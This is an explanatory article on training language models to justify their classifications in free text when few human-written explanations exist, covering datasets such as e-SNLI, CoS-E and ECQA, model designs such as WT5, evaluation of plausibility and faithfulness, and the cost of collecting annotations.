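# Training models to explain their predictions in words when few written explanations exist

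## Models that explain their predictions in words

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, or "true" or "false" for a claim. Most classifiers output only the label. Since the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers can process human language, have also trained models that justify each label in a sentence or two. They call the justification a free-text explanation (or, in many papers, a "natural language explanation", or NLE), and a model that generates both the label and the explanation a self-rationalization model. Such models usually learn from examples with explanations written by people. Writing explanations is slow and expensive, and nobody has done it for most tasks, so many researchers have studied how to train these models when few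 written explanations exist.

The standard source of training examples is e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs with explanations by crowdworkers. Its task is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. In one item, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," so the correct label is contradiction. The crowdworker's explanation, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed," adds that the hands are in use, which neither sentence states.

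### Free-text explanations and highlights

A highlight, also called an extractive explanation, is an older and simpler kind of explanation that consists only of words or sentences marked in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and sorts them into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations. Like free-text explanations, structured explanations are written in ordinary language, but their writers follow set rules, such as writing the explanation as a chain of separate facts.

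Highlights have the practical advantage that a researcher can delete the marked words from the input and see whether the prediction changes. But many predictions depend on information that is not in the input. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence", where the task is to decide who "they" refers to. The answer is the city government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters and protesters do not usually refuse permits out of fear. Highlights cannot express that reason because the sentence does not state it.

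Highlights can also leave the direction of an inference unclear. Camburu and colleagues point out that if a model highlights "woman", "person", "mountain" and "outdoors" to explain an entailment, a reader cannot tell whether it has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or even which words it paired together. Neutral labels are even harder to justify with highlights, because they mean that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that only free text really justifies a neutral label.

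Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model generates intermediate steps before its answer, is also free text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes it from free-text explanations because researchers introduced it mainly to make answers more accurate and only later began treating the steps as explanations.

### The tasks that recur

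Besides NLI, the experiments on scarce explanations keep returning to a few tasks that need everyday knowledge.

In commonsense question answering, the model picks the right answer to a question from three or five choices. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for such questions. One question is what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The answer is "have fun", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." ECQA, a later dataset for five-choice questions, also includes explanations of why the wrong choices are wrong.

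In ComVE (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020, *SemEval-2020 Task 4*), a model is given two similar sentences and must pick the one that makes no sense. For example, John puts a turkey into a fridge in one sentence and an elephant in the other. The explanation must give the reason he cannot put an elephant there. Each nonsensical sentence comes with three reasons written by people.

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) is a set of about 44,000 pronoun problems. Each problem has a gap where the pronoun would be and two candidates to fill it. In one, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. The dataset includes labels but no explanations.

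### Predict then explain, or explain then predict

A model that outputs a label and an explanation has to generate them in some order. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label and $z$ for the explanation. A predict-then-explain model chooses the label from the input and then generates the explanation from the input and the label together:

$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y)$$

An explain-then-predict model generates the explanation from the input alone, and a classifier then infers the label:

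$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

In some explain-then-predict systems the classifier receives only $z$ and never the original input. Rajani and colleagues call predict-then-explain "rationalization" and explain-then-predict "reasoning".

Camburu and colleagues tried both orders on e-SNLI, starting from InferSent, an existing NLI network. Its encoder, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, turns the premise into a vector $u$ and the hypothesis into a vector $v$. A classifier takes $u$, $v$, their absolute difference and their elementwise product, and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. For predict-then-explain, the researchers added a decoder, a second recurrent network that takes the same vectors and generates the explanation one word at a time. To tie the explanation to the label, they made the label the first word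 of the explanation. They used the correct label during training and the classifier's predicted label at test time.

The network trains on both outputs at once, with the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Each term is a negative log-likelihood, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the right output. The terms need weighting because they differ greatly in size, and without it training would mostly reduce the explanation loss. The label is one choice among three, so a classifier that gives each label equal probability has a label loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The explanation loss is a sum over all the words. The finished model's perplexity on explanations was 10.58, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten or eleven equally likely words. This is a loss of roughly 2.4 per word, or 28 for a twelve-word explanation.

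Camburu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on held-out data. Based on the rough numbers above, the explanation still accounts for most of the loss at 0.6, so this value probably doesn't make the two terms equal.

Explain-then-predict uses two separately trained networks. One generates an explanation from the sentence pair, with no label in front of it. The other receives only the explanation and outputs a label. This can work on e-SNLI because the human explanations usually reveal the label. A classifier given only the human explanation predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time. The method would not work where the same explanation fits more than one label. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person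 in the park".

| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | none generated |
| Predict then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The researchers graded explanations by hand on the first 100 test items, with partial credit for explanations that gave only some of the required arguments. The 34.68% figure covers only the 80 items the predict-then-explain model labelled correctly. "Attention" means the decoder could draw on individual words of the premise and hypothesis at each step, instead of one fixed summary.

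Explaining first lowered label accuracy by about two points and, in the best case, nearly doubled the share of correct explanations. But the order was not the only difference between the models, and attention alone accounts for about 14 points of the gain in correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues also selected the predict-then-explain model only for label accuracy and the explain-then-predict models only for how well they predicted the words of explanations, so some of the remaining gap may come from selection. The figures are also dated, since the networks were small recurrent ones without language-model pretraining, and pretrained models overtook them within two years.

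Later models also had to either explain first or predict first. Rajani and colleagues had one pretrained model generate an explanation for each commonsense question, then gave the question and explanation to a second model that chose the answer. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%, so explaining first can help when the explanation adds knowledge and the classifier still sees the question.

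The evidence is less favorable for systems in which the classifier sees only the explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained classifiers on human-written explanations with and without the original input. On e-SNLI, whose crowdworkers were told to write self-contained explanations, adding the input raised accuracy only from 97.67% to 98.72%. On the five-choice version of CoS-E, it raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%. People explaining an answer assume the reader knows the question, so a classifier that doesn't see the question is solving a different task.

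Wiegreffe and colleagues found a second weakness. A model that writes an explanation before a label is predicted must in effect choose a label anyway, although it was never trained on labels. They generated explanations for five-choice CoS-E questions in two ways and gave them to the same classifier. The classifier chose the right answer 45.45% of the time with explanations from a model trained only on explanations, and 53.15% of the time with explanations from a single model trained to output the label and explanation together. The single model also needs half as many parameters as two separate models.

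### An explanation as more target text

T5, a family of pretrained language models from Google, made the single model practical by treating every task as turning one text into another. To classify a film review, T5 takes the review as input and generates a word such as "negative", so it does not need a classification layer with one output per label.

Narang and colleagues extended this scheme to explanations with few changes. They put the word "explain" before the input and added "explanation:" and the explanation after the label in the target text. For a review whose author thought the acting was terrible, the target becomes "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". If the input doesn't include "explain", the target is only the label, so one model can train on examples with and without explanations. They named the model WT5, short for "Why, T5?".

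*Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations* (Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues, 2021) extends the format to other tasks. In the table, italics mark the parts that vary between examples.

| Dataset | Input text | Target text |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | explain nli premise: *premise* hypothesis: *hypothesis* | *relation* explanation: *explanation* |
| WinoGrande | explain WinoGrande schema: *text with a gap* options: *option 1*, *option 2* | *correct option* explanation: *explanation* |
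| ComVE | explain ComVE Sentence 1: *sentence* Sentence 2: *sentence* | *number of the nonsensical sentence* explanation: *explanation* |

Training needs no new loss. If the target consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ (words or pieces of words), the model minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The target text starts with the label, which takes a token or two, and the rest is the explanation. The same loss covers both, so the model no longer needs the decoder for explanations or the weight $\alpha$. This is convenient when explanations are scarce, since adding one to a training example only makes its target longer.

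The format also puts the label before the explanation, so the model computes $p(y \mid x)$ and then $p(z \mid x, y)$. This is predict-then-explain with one set of weights for both steps. The wording of the explanation cannot have produced the label, because the label is complete before the explanation begins.

### What makes an explanation good

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier papers often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what led the model to its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to show how the model reached it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is worse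 off than with no explanation.

Training on human explanations favours plausibility, because the loss falls as the output becomes more like what a person would write. No term in the loss compares the explanation with the computation that produced the label. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their model, WT5, could simply make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters cannot judge it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers cannot use the deletion test for highlights either, because a free-text explanation is not part of the input. The usual scores for free-text explanations therefore measure plausibility.

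The most trusted of them is a human score whose rules come from Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, a benchmark for explanations about images. Annotators first solve the task themselves, which shows that they have understood it. They then answer whether the explanation justifies the answer, and each reply has a value:

- yes: 1
- weak yes: 2/3
- weak no: 1/3
- no: 0

Three annotators rate each explanation, and the score is the average, often multiplied by 100. For example, replies of yes, weak yes and no give (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 56 out of 100. Perfect scores are not a realistic target. When Kayser and colleagues had annotators rate the existing explanations in a version of e-SNLI with pictures as premises, the replies they reported give a score of about 76.

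The explanation score counts only examples that the model labelled correctly, on the assumption that no good explanation supports a wrong label. A model with poor accuracy can therefore still score well on the few examples it gets right. To correct for this, Kayser and colleagues multiply the explanation score by the accuracy, so a model with 80% accuracy and an explanation score of 50 gets 40 overall. Many later papers report the two numbers separately, and readers have to consider both.

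Human ratings cost money, so papers also report automatic measures that compare a generated explanation with a human-written one. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words, usually one to four words long, that the two share. An explanation that makes the same point in different words therefore scores low. For example, two of the human reasons for the elephant sentence in ComVE are "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge" and "Most of the fridges aren't large enough to contain an elephant", and the longest run they share is "an elephant".

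BERTScore, by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. A pretrained model called BERT assigns each token a vector that depends on its context, so that "bigger" and "large" can count as close. The calculation, following the formulas in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), finds for every token of the human explanation the most similar token in the generated one and averages these similarities to get $P_r$. It does the same in the other direction to get $P_h$, and combines them:

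$$\text{BERTScore} = \frac{2 P_r P_h}{P_r + P_h}$$

Of ten automatic measures that Kayser and colleagues compared with human ratings, BERTScore agreed best, though still weakly.

In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) set BERTScore to zero wherever the label is wrong, so their averages depend partly on label accuracy. In two of their e-SNLI experiments, label accuracy was 40.7% and 75.0%, and the average BERTScore was 36.5 and 67.5. Dividing each average by the accuracy gives about 90 per correctly labelled item in both experiments. The higher average therefore reflects better labels, with hardly any change in how closely the explanations resemble human ones.

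## Why written explanations are needed, and what they cost to collect

Labels alone are enough to train an accurate classifier, but not to train a model to explain its predictions, because people justify the same label in different ways. For part of e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations of each sentence pair and used BLEU to compare the third with the other two. The score was only 22.51 out of 100. Their predict-then-explain model scored 22.40, although only about a third of its explanations were correct.

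### What a loss on labels leaves open

Suppose a researcher trains a self-rationalization model on labels only. If the model predicts first, the loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The explanation $z$ does not appear in it, so training has no reason to improve the explanations. If the model explains first, the label does depend on the explanation, and the loss becomes an average over the explanations the model might generate:

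$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

This loss is low whenever $z$ helps the classifier find the right label, even if $z$ gives no reason for that label. In NLI, the generator could output "red" for entailment, "green" for contradiction and "blue" for neutral. The classifier could learn this code and predict labels just as accurately, although the explanations would be worthless.

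Highlights are easier to learn this way. One part of the model selects words and another part predicts the label from the selected words alone. Let $m$ be a list of zeros and ones, one for each word of the input, and let $m \odot x$ be the input with the unselected words deleted. A typical loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid m \odot x) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty for each selected word. Wiegreffe and Marasović credit Lei and colleagues with the two conditions behind this approach: a highlight should be short and coherent, and it should suffice for the prediction in place of the full text. The loss covers sufficiency and shortness without any human highlights. The result is also readable, because a person wrote the words and they keep their meaning. A selector could still cheat, for example by keeping a comma in negative reviews and a full stop in positive ones, but it can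 only use what is in the input.

A free-text generator has far more possible outputs than a model that highlights input words. A 20-word input has $2^{20}$ possible highlights, or about a million. The decoder that Camburu and colleagues trained chose each word from about 12,000, which allows roughly $10^{49}$ different twelve-word strings. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, and the label loss does not favour the readable ones.

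### Free text from answers alone

Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, trained a system without written explanations to answer commonsense questions with five choices. A pretrained language model reads the question and generates a few words, and a classifier uses those words to pick an answer. The only training signal is whether the answer is right.

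Training the generator is difficult because its output is discrete words. A small change in the generator's weights usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the loss has no useful gradient. Latcinnik and Berant used a standard workaround, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. The generator passes on actual words when the system computes an answer, but the system computes gradients as if the output were a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, which changes smoothly with the generator's weights.

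A strong classifier causes a different problem, because it can answer the question by itself and ignore the generated text. Latcinnik and Berant therefore added a deliberately weak classifier that never sees the question. It scores each answer $a$ by its average similarity to the generated text $z$:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|z|\,|a|} \sum_{j} \sum_{k} e(z_j)^\top e(a_k)$$

Here $e(\cdot)$ is a word's vector, and $|z|$ and $|a|$ are the numbers of words in $z$ and $a$. The weak classifier can only succeed if the generated words resemble the right answer, so the generator must produce meaningful text. The researchers also tried penalising the generator for departing from the original language model, to keep words from drifting from their ordinary meanings.

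When the system included the weak classifier, the strong classifier clearly used the generated text. The best version of this system got 70.9% of held-out questions right, which fell to 60.7% when the researchers blanked out the text. Some of the drop may have come from the blank itself, since the classifier had never seen one in training. Without the weak classifier, the strong classifier got 70.0% right whether or not the text was blanked out. An ordinary model that generated no text scored 71.0%.

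The generated text is less impressive as explanation. Asked where an unused chess set might be stored, the best system generated "cupboard drawer cabinet closet basement", which is a list of the five most probable next words rather than a sentence. Versions that generated three words in sequence tended to repeat themselves ("cupboard cupboard cupboard"), and penalties against repetition lowered accuracy. Graduate students gave the five-word lists an average of 0.74 on a scale from 0 (not reasonable) to 1 (reasonable). But a list of storage places can be a reasonable response without explaining why a chess set would be in one. The weak classifier rewards similarity to the answer, and the generator learned to produce near-synonyms of it.

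### Explanations borrowed from other sources

Another way to avoid collecting explanations is to assemble training explanations automatically from models and datasets built for other purposes, which is a form of distant supervision. Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*. They worked on defeasible inference, a task related to NLI in which a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the hypothesis that a group is having a work meeting becomes more likely if the new fact is that the group is in a conference room.

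The researchers gathered candidate explanations from several sources. They prompted GPT-2, an early language model, with openings such as "The definition of … is", and did the same with a version of GPT-2 they had trained further on a database of everyday facts. They also used a model that predicts the causes and effects of events, and a copy of WT5 that they trained on e-SNLI and applied to the new task by adding the new fact to the premise. A classifier, also trained on e-SNLI, scored how strongly each candidate supported the correct label, and the researchers kept the top 10%. This left about eight explanations per example and more than 730,000 training items, without requiring any new human explanations.

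In a sample, human judges found that only 8.67% of the explanations for strengthening facts and 11.83% of those for weakening facts explained the label. Explanations from the WT5 copy did better, at 63.41% and 64.44%, but they made up only about 7% of the training data.

Models trained on this mixture produced better explanations than those in their training data. When the researchers gave the best model the correct label and asked only for an explanation, judges found 47% of its output explanatory for strengthening facts and 33% for weakening facts. But nearly all the successes fit a few templates. For strengthening facts, 64.9% of the successes were statements that the fact implies the hypothesis or the reverse. For weakening facts, a common form was "Something cannot be [fact] and [hypothesis] at the same time". A model given the label can fill in such a template without working out why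 the label is correct. When the models had to predict the label as well as explain it, the explanatory share fell to between 1% and 8.5%.

The method also depended on human explanations more than the phrase "no additional annotation" suggests. When Brahman and colleagues removed every source except the WT5 copy, the explanatory shares hardly changed, at 50.5% and 29%. The other sources improved factual correctness, especially for weakening facts, where it was 58% with them and 32.5% without. But the model seems to have learned to explain mostly from the explanations that crowdworkers wrote for e-SNLI.

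### Correct labels without the reasons

An experiment by Camburu and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to predict labels without learning the reasons for them, in which case it needs more than help with putting reasons into words. The Stanford NLI dataset, the source of the sentence pairs explained in e-SNLI, contains accidental clues to the labels. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in hypotheses that contradict the premise, and "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in hypotheses that follow from it. Earlier researchers had found that a model could label 67% of the test pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with about a third by guessing.

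Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict the label and another to generate an explanation, both from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test items, the first network predicted 66 labels correctly, while the second generated 6.83 correct explanations, counting partial credit.

The tenfold difference in difficulty they describe is a bit misleading, because guessing produces many correct labels and almost no correct explanations. A fairer comparison uses the models that saw both sentences. On the same 100 items, the predict-then-explain model got 80 labels right, and the explain-then-predict model without attention got 49.8 explanations right. Hiding the premise therefore removed 14 of 80 correct labels and about 43 of 50 correct explanations. A model can get most of the labels right while lacking nearly all the information it would need to justify them. Training on labels rewards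 this, whereas a written explanation, like the one about holding a stick, mentions something in the premise that the model could otherwise ignore.

### Collecting e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues collected the explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and had to explain the label in two steps.

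The worker first highlighted the words that mattered. The rules depended on the label:

- entailment: at least one word in the premise
- contradiction: at least one word in each sentence
- neutral: words in the hypothesis only

The worker then wrote the explanation, using at least half of the highlighted words with the same spelling, since requiring all of them would have led to ungrammatical sentences. It also had to include words that were not highlighted, on the theory that a real explanation connects the key words with something. The web page rejected explanations of fewer than three words and copies of either sentence. Workers were asked to write explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women", and were discouraged from referring to "they" without saying who is meant.

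These checks did not stop workers from filling in templates. A typical one was "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair. The researchers listed templates (56, by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count) and searched the whole dataset for explanations within ten character edits of one. They found that 11% matched, and had workers rewrite those.

Finally, they graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones. The error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. The overall rate is lower than the class rates suggest, since about a third of the pairs in the dataset are entailments and an equal mix of the three classes would give about 12%. Either the sample contained unusually few entailments or one of the figures is wrong.

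Entailment was hardest partly because the rules were stricter. An explanation had to cover every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, whereas one good point was enough for the other labels. Workers had an incentive to write little, so they often gave only one point. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is also almost a shortened copy of the premise, so there is hardly anything to explain and workers repeated the sentence.

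Another number in the paper is certainly wrong. It reports that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, which would total 5.4 million, but the corpus has only about 570,000 pairs. Dividing the pairs by the workers gives an average of about 90, so the printed figure is probably ten times too high.

The correction matters because Wiegreffe and Marasović cite the 860 figure as an example of too few people writing too much of a dataset. Other researchers had observed models picking up the habits of individual writers in datasets with one writer for every 100 to 1,000 examples. An average of about 90 explanations per worker is just below that range. But the paper also gives a standard deviation of 403, more than four times that average. If this figure is right, the work was spread very unevenly, and at least one worker must have written about 1,900 explanations.

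### CoS-E and its replacement

Mechanical Turk workers also wrote the explanations in CoS-E after highlighting words, but they had fewer rules to follow. Rajani and colleagues rejected explanations that just copied part of the question or an answer choice, and replaced those that followed templates such as "[answer] is the only option that is correct". Some explanations passed these checks despite having nothing to do with the question. Narang and colleagues quote a question about what people fill with ink to print, where the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications". Another explanation, for a question about children and "cooties", reads "american horror comedy film directed".

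Such entries are fairly common. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is given as the explanation for 529 different questions in the five-choice version of CoS-E, almost 5% of the dataset. They suspect a single worker. In *COPA-SSE*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) report that one of them read 1,200 randomly chosen CoS-E explanations and found only a small fraction acceptable. This was one person's judgement, but the other evidence makes it hard to dismiss. A model that closely imitates these explanations has learned to write poor ones, and an automatic metric that compares a model's output with them can give sensible explanations low scores.

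Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, used a more careful process to collect explanations for the same questions. To build their dataset, ECQA, they hired a private annotation firm with its own quality-control team. For each question, an annotator listed separate facts that support the right answer and facts that rule out the wrong ones, then combined them into a paragraph. The paragraphs average 49.5 words, against 6.8 for CoS-E explanations. Three judges compared the two datasets on 100 questions without being told which was which, and preferred ECQA overall in 92.33% of comparisons and CoS-E in 0.33%.

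The judges also rated completeness and the refutation of wrong answers, which were aims of ECQA but not of CoS-E, and the difference in length probably showed them which dataset each explanation came from. Still, CoS-E could have won on conciseness and did not. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) gives an example in which ECQA's explanation is odd too. The question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, and the right answer is "meow". CoS-E's explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". ECQA's is "A cat can meow but cannot see the king." This rules out seeing the king, which was one of the wrong choices, but it doesn't explain why meowing is a better answer than sleeping all day.

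### The supply of datasets

The table gives the sizes of some of the main free-text datasets in Wiegreffe and Marasović's 2021 review. "Existing text" means researchers extracted the explanations automatically, for example from published fact-checking articles.

| Dataset | Task | Source of explanations | Examples explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | natural language inference | crowdworkers | about 569,000 |
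| SBIC | social bias in posts | crowdworkers | 48,923 |
| ChangeMyView | persuasiveness of arguments | crowdworkers | 37,718 |
| LIAR-PLUS | checking political claims | existing text | 12,836 |
| PUBHEALTH | checking health claims | existing text | 11,832 |
| CoS-E (five-choice) | commonsense questions | crowdworkers | 10,962 |
| ECQA | commonsense questions | annotation firm | 10,962 |
| Sen-Making | spotting nonsensical sentences | students and researchers | 2,021 |
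| WinoWhy | pronoun problems | crowdworkers | 273 |

e-SNLI is larger than all the other text-only datasets of free-text explanations in the review combined. This is one reason why so many experiments start from NLI, whatever task they are really about. The languages are even less varied than the tasks. Of the 65 datasets of all kinds, only one was not in English, as far as the reviewers knew, and it contains highlights for machine translation. Anyone who wanted a model to explain itself in Spanish or Hindi had no human-written free-text explanations from this collection to train on.

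Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting explanations in two stages. In the simpler version, some workers write explanations and others judge them. They prefer "collect and edit", in which the second group corrects the drafts. They expect editing to catch errors, reduce the influence of individual writers' habits and make the wording more varied. Their evidence comes mostly from related work. In one NLI study, hypotheses that workers edited contained fewer accidental clues than ones they wrote from scratch. This result is encouraging, but the study did not test editing on free-text explanations.

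In *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2023) had workers write a reason for accepting or rejecting each of the four answers to a question from graduate admission exams. Other workers then saw one of the reasons and had to say which answer it was about. Only 3,828 of the 4,800 reasons passed this check, a failure rate of one in five. The writers had passed a two-stage qualification test and read detailed instructions, which suggests that writing such reasons is difficult.

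For some tasks, better procedures may not help much. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that people may struggle to explain how to detect deception or predict whether a defendant will reoffend, even after intensive training. A dataset can contain correct labels for such tasks because somebody later found out what happened. A worker who sees the label can write an explanation that fits it, but has no special knowledge of which details predict the outcome. A model trained on these explanations would learn to generate similar ones. A milder version of this problem arises whenever workers explain labels that other people chose. A worker who disagrees with a label has to guess at somebody else's reasoning, so Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest asking workers whether they agree with the label before they explain it.

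### What an explanation costs

Highlights are cheap to collect, judging by published pay rates. *ER-Test* (2022) reports paying $0.25 for labelling a text and $0.35 for labelling it and highlighting the evidence, so the highlight added $0.10.

Written explanations cost several times as much. For COPA-SSE, Brassard and colleagues paid $0.30 per explanation in the first round, plus another $0.30 for five other workers to rate it. At first, only 38% of the explanations averaged at least 3.5 out of 5. The researchers then invited the best writers back at $0.40 per explanation, and the share rose to 44%. The total, including Mechanical Turk's fees but not the trial runs, was $8,651.16 for 9,747 explanations, or about $0.89 each. These explanations are short and only partly free-form, since workers joined their own phrases with a connecting phrase from a list.

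The $0.89 is an average over all the explanations, including those that workers rated poorly. If only the 44% with good ratings count, each one cost about $2.02.

At $0.89 to $2.02 per explanation, a dataset of 10,000 explanations, roughly the size of CoS-E, would cost about $9,000 to $20,000. A dataset the size of e-SNLI would cost between $500,000 and $1.15 million. If each explanation took two minutes to write, the larger dataset would take about 19,000 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person. These estimates leave out the researchers' time for designing instructions, testing workers and reading samples.

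By the same arithmetic, 300 explanations cost about $270 to $600, a small expense for most research groups if crowdworkers can do the task. Methods that need fewer explanations are therefore useful mainly when they reduce the number needed from many thousands to hundreds, or when a usable explanation costs more than a dollar or two.

### Why the cost recurs

A large dataset would only need to be paid for once if its explanations worked for other tasks. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an unusually favourable case. The premises in e-SNLI were originally photo captions, so the researchers could replace each premise with its photograph and keep the hypothesis, label and explanation. They checked 100 of the resulting items. Among those whose label was still correct, only 57% of the explanations were relevant.

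In one of the failures, the original premise says that a man is cooking in his apartment, the hypothesis says that an Asian man is cooking, and the explanation is "Cooking in his apartment is cooking." This is adequate, though not very informative, when the premise and hypothesis are both sentences. When a photograph replaces the written premise, the label is still correct, but a good explanation would have to mention what in the picture shows that the man is cooking.

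Do and colleagues had workers write new explanations for the neutral items in the validation and test sets, but left the training set unchanged. A sample of the new explanations scored 83.5% for relevance. A predict-then-explain model trained on the unchanged set gave relevant explanations for only 20% of the items it labelled correctly, compared with 34.68% for a similar model trained and tested on the original sentences. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the old explanations may not account for the whole gap, but the researchers thought that collecting new explanations for the entire dataset would probably help.

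If explanations transfer this badly between two versions of one task, a new subject will usually need its own. In medicine, law and science, the people who write them also need to know the subject. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for highlights, hired four medical professionals for a task about the results of medical trials. Each document took them 31 minutes on average and cost about $13, though they only had to mark passages rather than write explanations. At that rate, 300 documents would cost $3,900 and take 155 hours, and 10,000 would cost $130,000.

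Wiegreffe and Marasović's review lists several datasets in which experts highlighted evidence in medical trials, scientific claims or court cases, but no free-text dataset for which researchers hired experts to write explanations. PUBHEALTH took its explanations of health claims from existing text, which is possible only where professionals have already published their reasons.

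## Training when only some examples, or only another dataset, have explanations

Researchers who can pay for a few hundred explanations often already have many thousands of labels. Narang and colleagues designed WT5 to learn from both at once. They tested it on datasets where only some examples had explanations, and then on datasets with no explanations, using explanations from a different dataset to train it.

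### Mixed training with one keyword

Narang and colleagues fine-tune T5 with its usual loss on a mix of examples with and without explanations. In training, they put "explain" before the input only if the example has an explanation. The other examples have only the label as their target. At test time, they put "explain" before every input.

Let $E$ be the examples with explanations, $N$ the examples without, and $x^{+}$ the input $x$ with "explain" in front. The model then minimises

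$$L = -\sum_{(x,y) \in N} \log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{(x,y,z) \in E} \big[\log p(y \mid x^{+}) + \log p(z \mid x^{+}, y)\big]$$

Every example trains the model to predict labels, but only the examples in $E$ also train it to explain, through the last term.

The keyword also determines whether the model stops after the label. A label-only target ends there, so the model learns to stop at that point unless the input includes "explain". Without a keyword, the model would be trained on both kinds of target after similar inputs, and if explanations were rare, it would nearly always stop at the label.

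At test time every input has the keyword, but most of the label training used inputs without it. The method therefore works only if the model predicts labels equally well with and without the keyword. This is reasonable to expect, because the two inputs differ by one word and the same weights process both.

### Removing explanations and keeping the labels

To simulate a shortage of explanations, Narang and colleagues took datasets in which every example had an explanation, deleted most of the explanations and kept all the labels. They then trained WT5-11B, the version with 11 billion parameters.

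As the number of explanations for e-SNLI fell to 100, or about one for every 5,500 training pairs, label accuracy stayed roughly constant and BLEU declined gradually. Even with 100 explanations, BLEU was higher than the 27.6 that Camburu and colleagues reached in 2018 with all of them.

But 27.6 is a modest target, since WT5-11B scored 33.7 when trained on every explanation. BLEU scores also depend heavily on details of training and scoring. Narang and colleagues report 32.4 for WT5-Base, which has 220 million parameters. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) reports 27.7 for a T5 model of the same size trained on the same explanations. That gap is nearly as large as the one between WT5-11B and the 2018 model. Human ratings of the explanations from the 100-explanation model would be better evidence, but Narang and colleagues report none for e-SNLI.

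Jang and Lukasiewicz also varied the number of explanations. Their joint model generates the label and explanation in one output, as WT5 does, but they trained it only on the examples with explanations. They compared it with two separate T5 models, one that learns labels from all the examples and one that learns to explain a given label from the examples with explanations. The table shows their results on the e-SNLI test set.

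| Share of explanations kept | Joint model: accuracy | Joint model: BLEU | Separate models: accuracy | Separate models: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.65% | 25.91 | 90.81% | 27.83 |
| 30% | 89.14% | 27.05 | 90.81% | 28.91 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 27.68 | 90.81% | 29.36 |

BLEU falls slowly here too, by less than two points when 90% of the explanations are removed. But this is a much easier test than having only 100 explanations, because a tenth of e-SNLI is still about 55,000.

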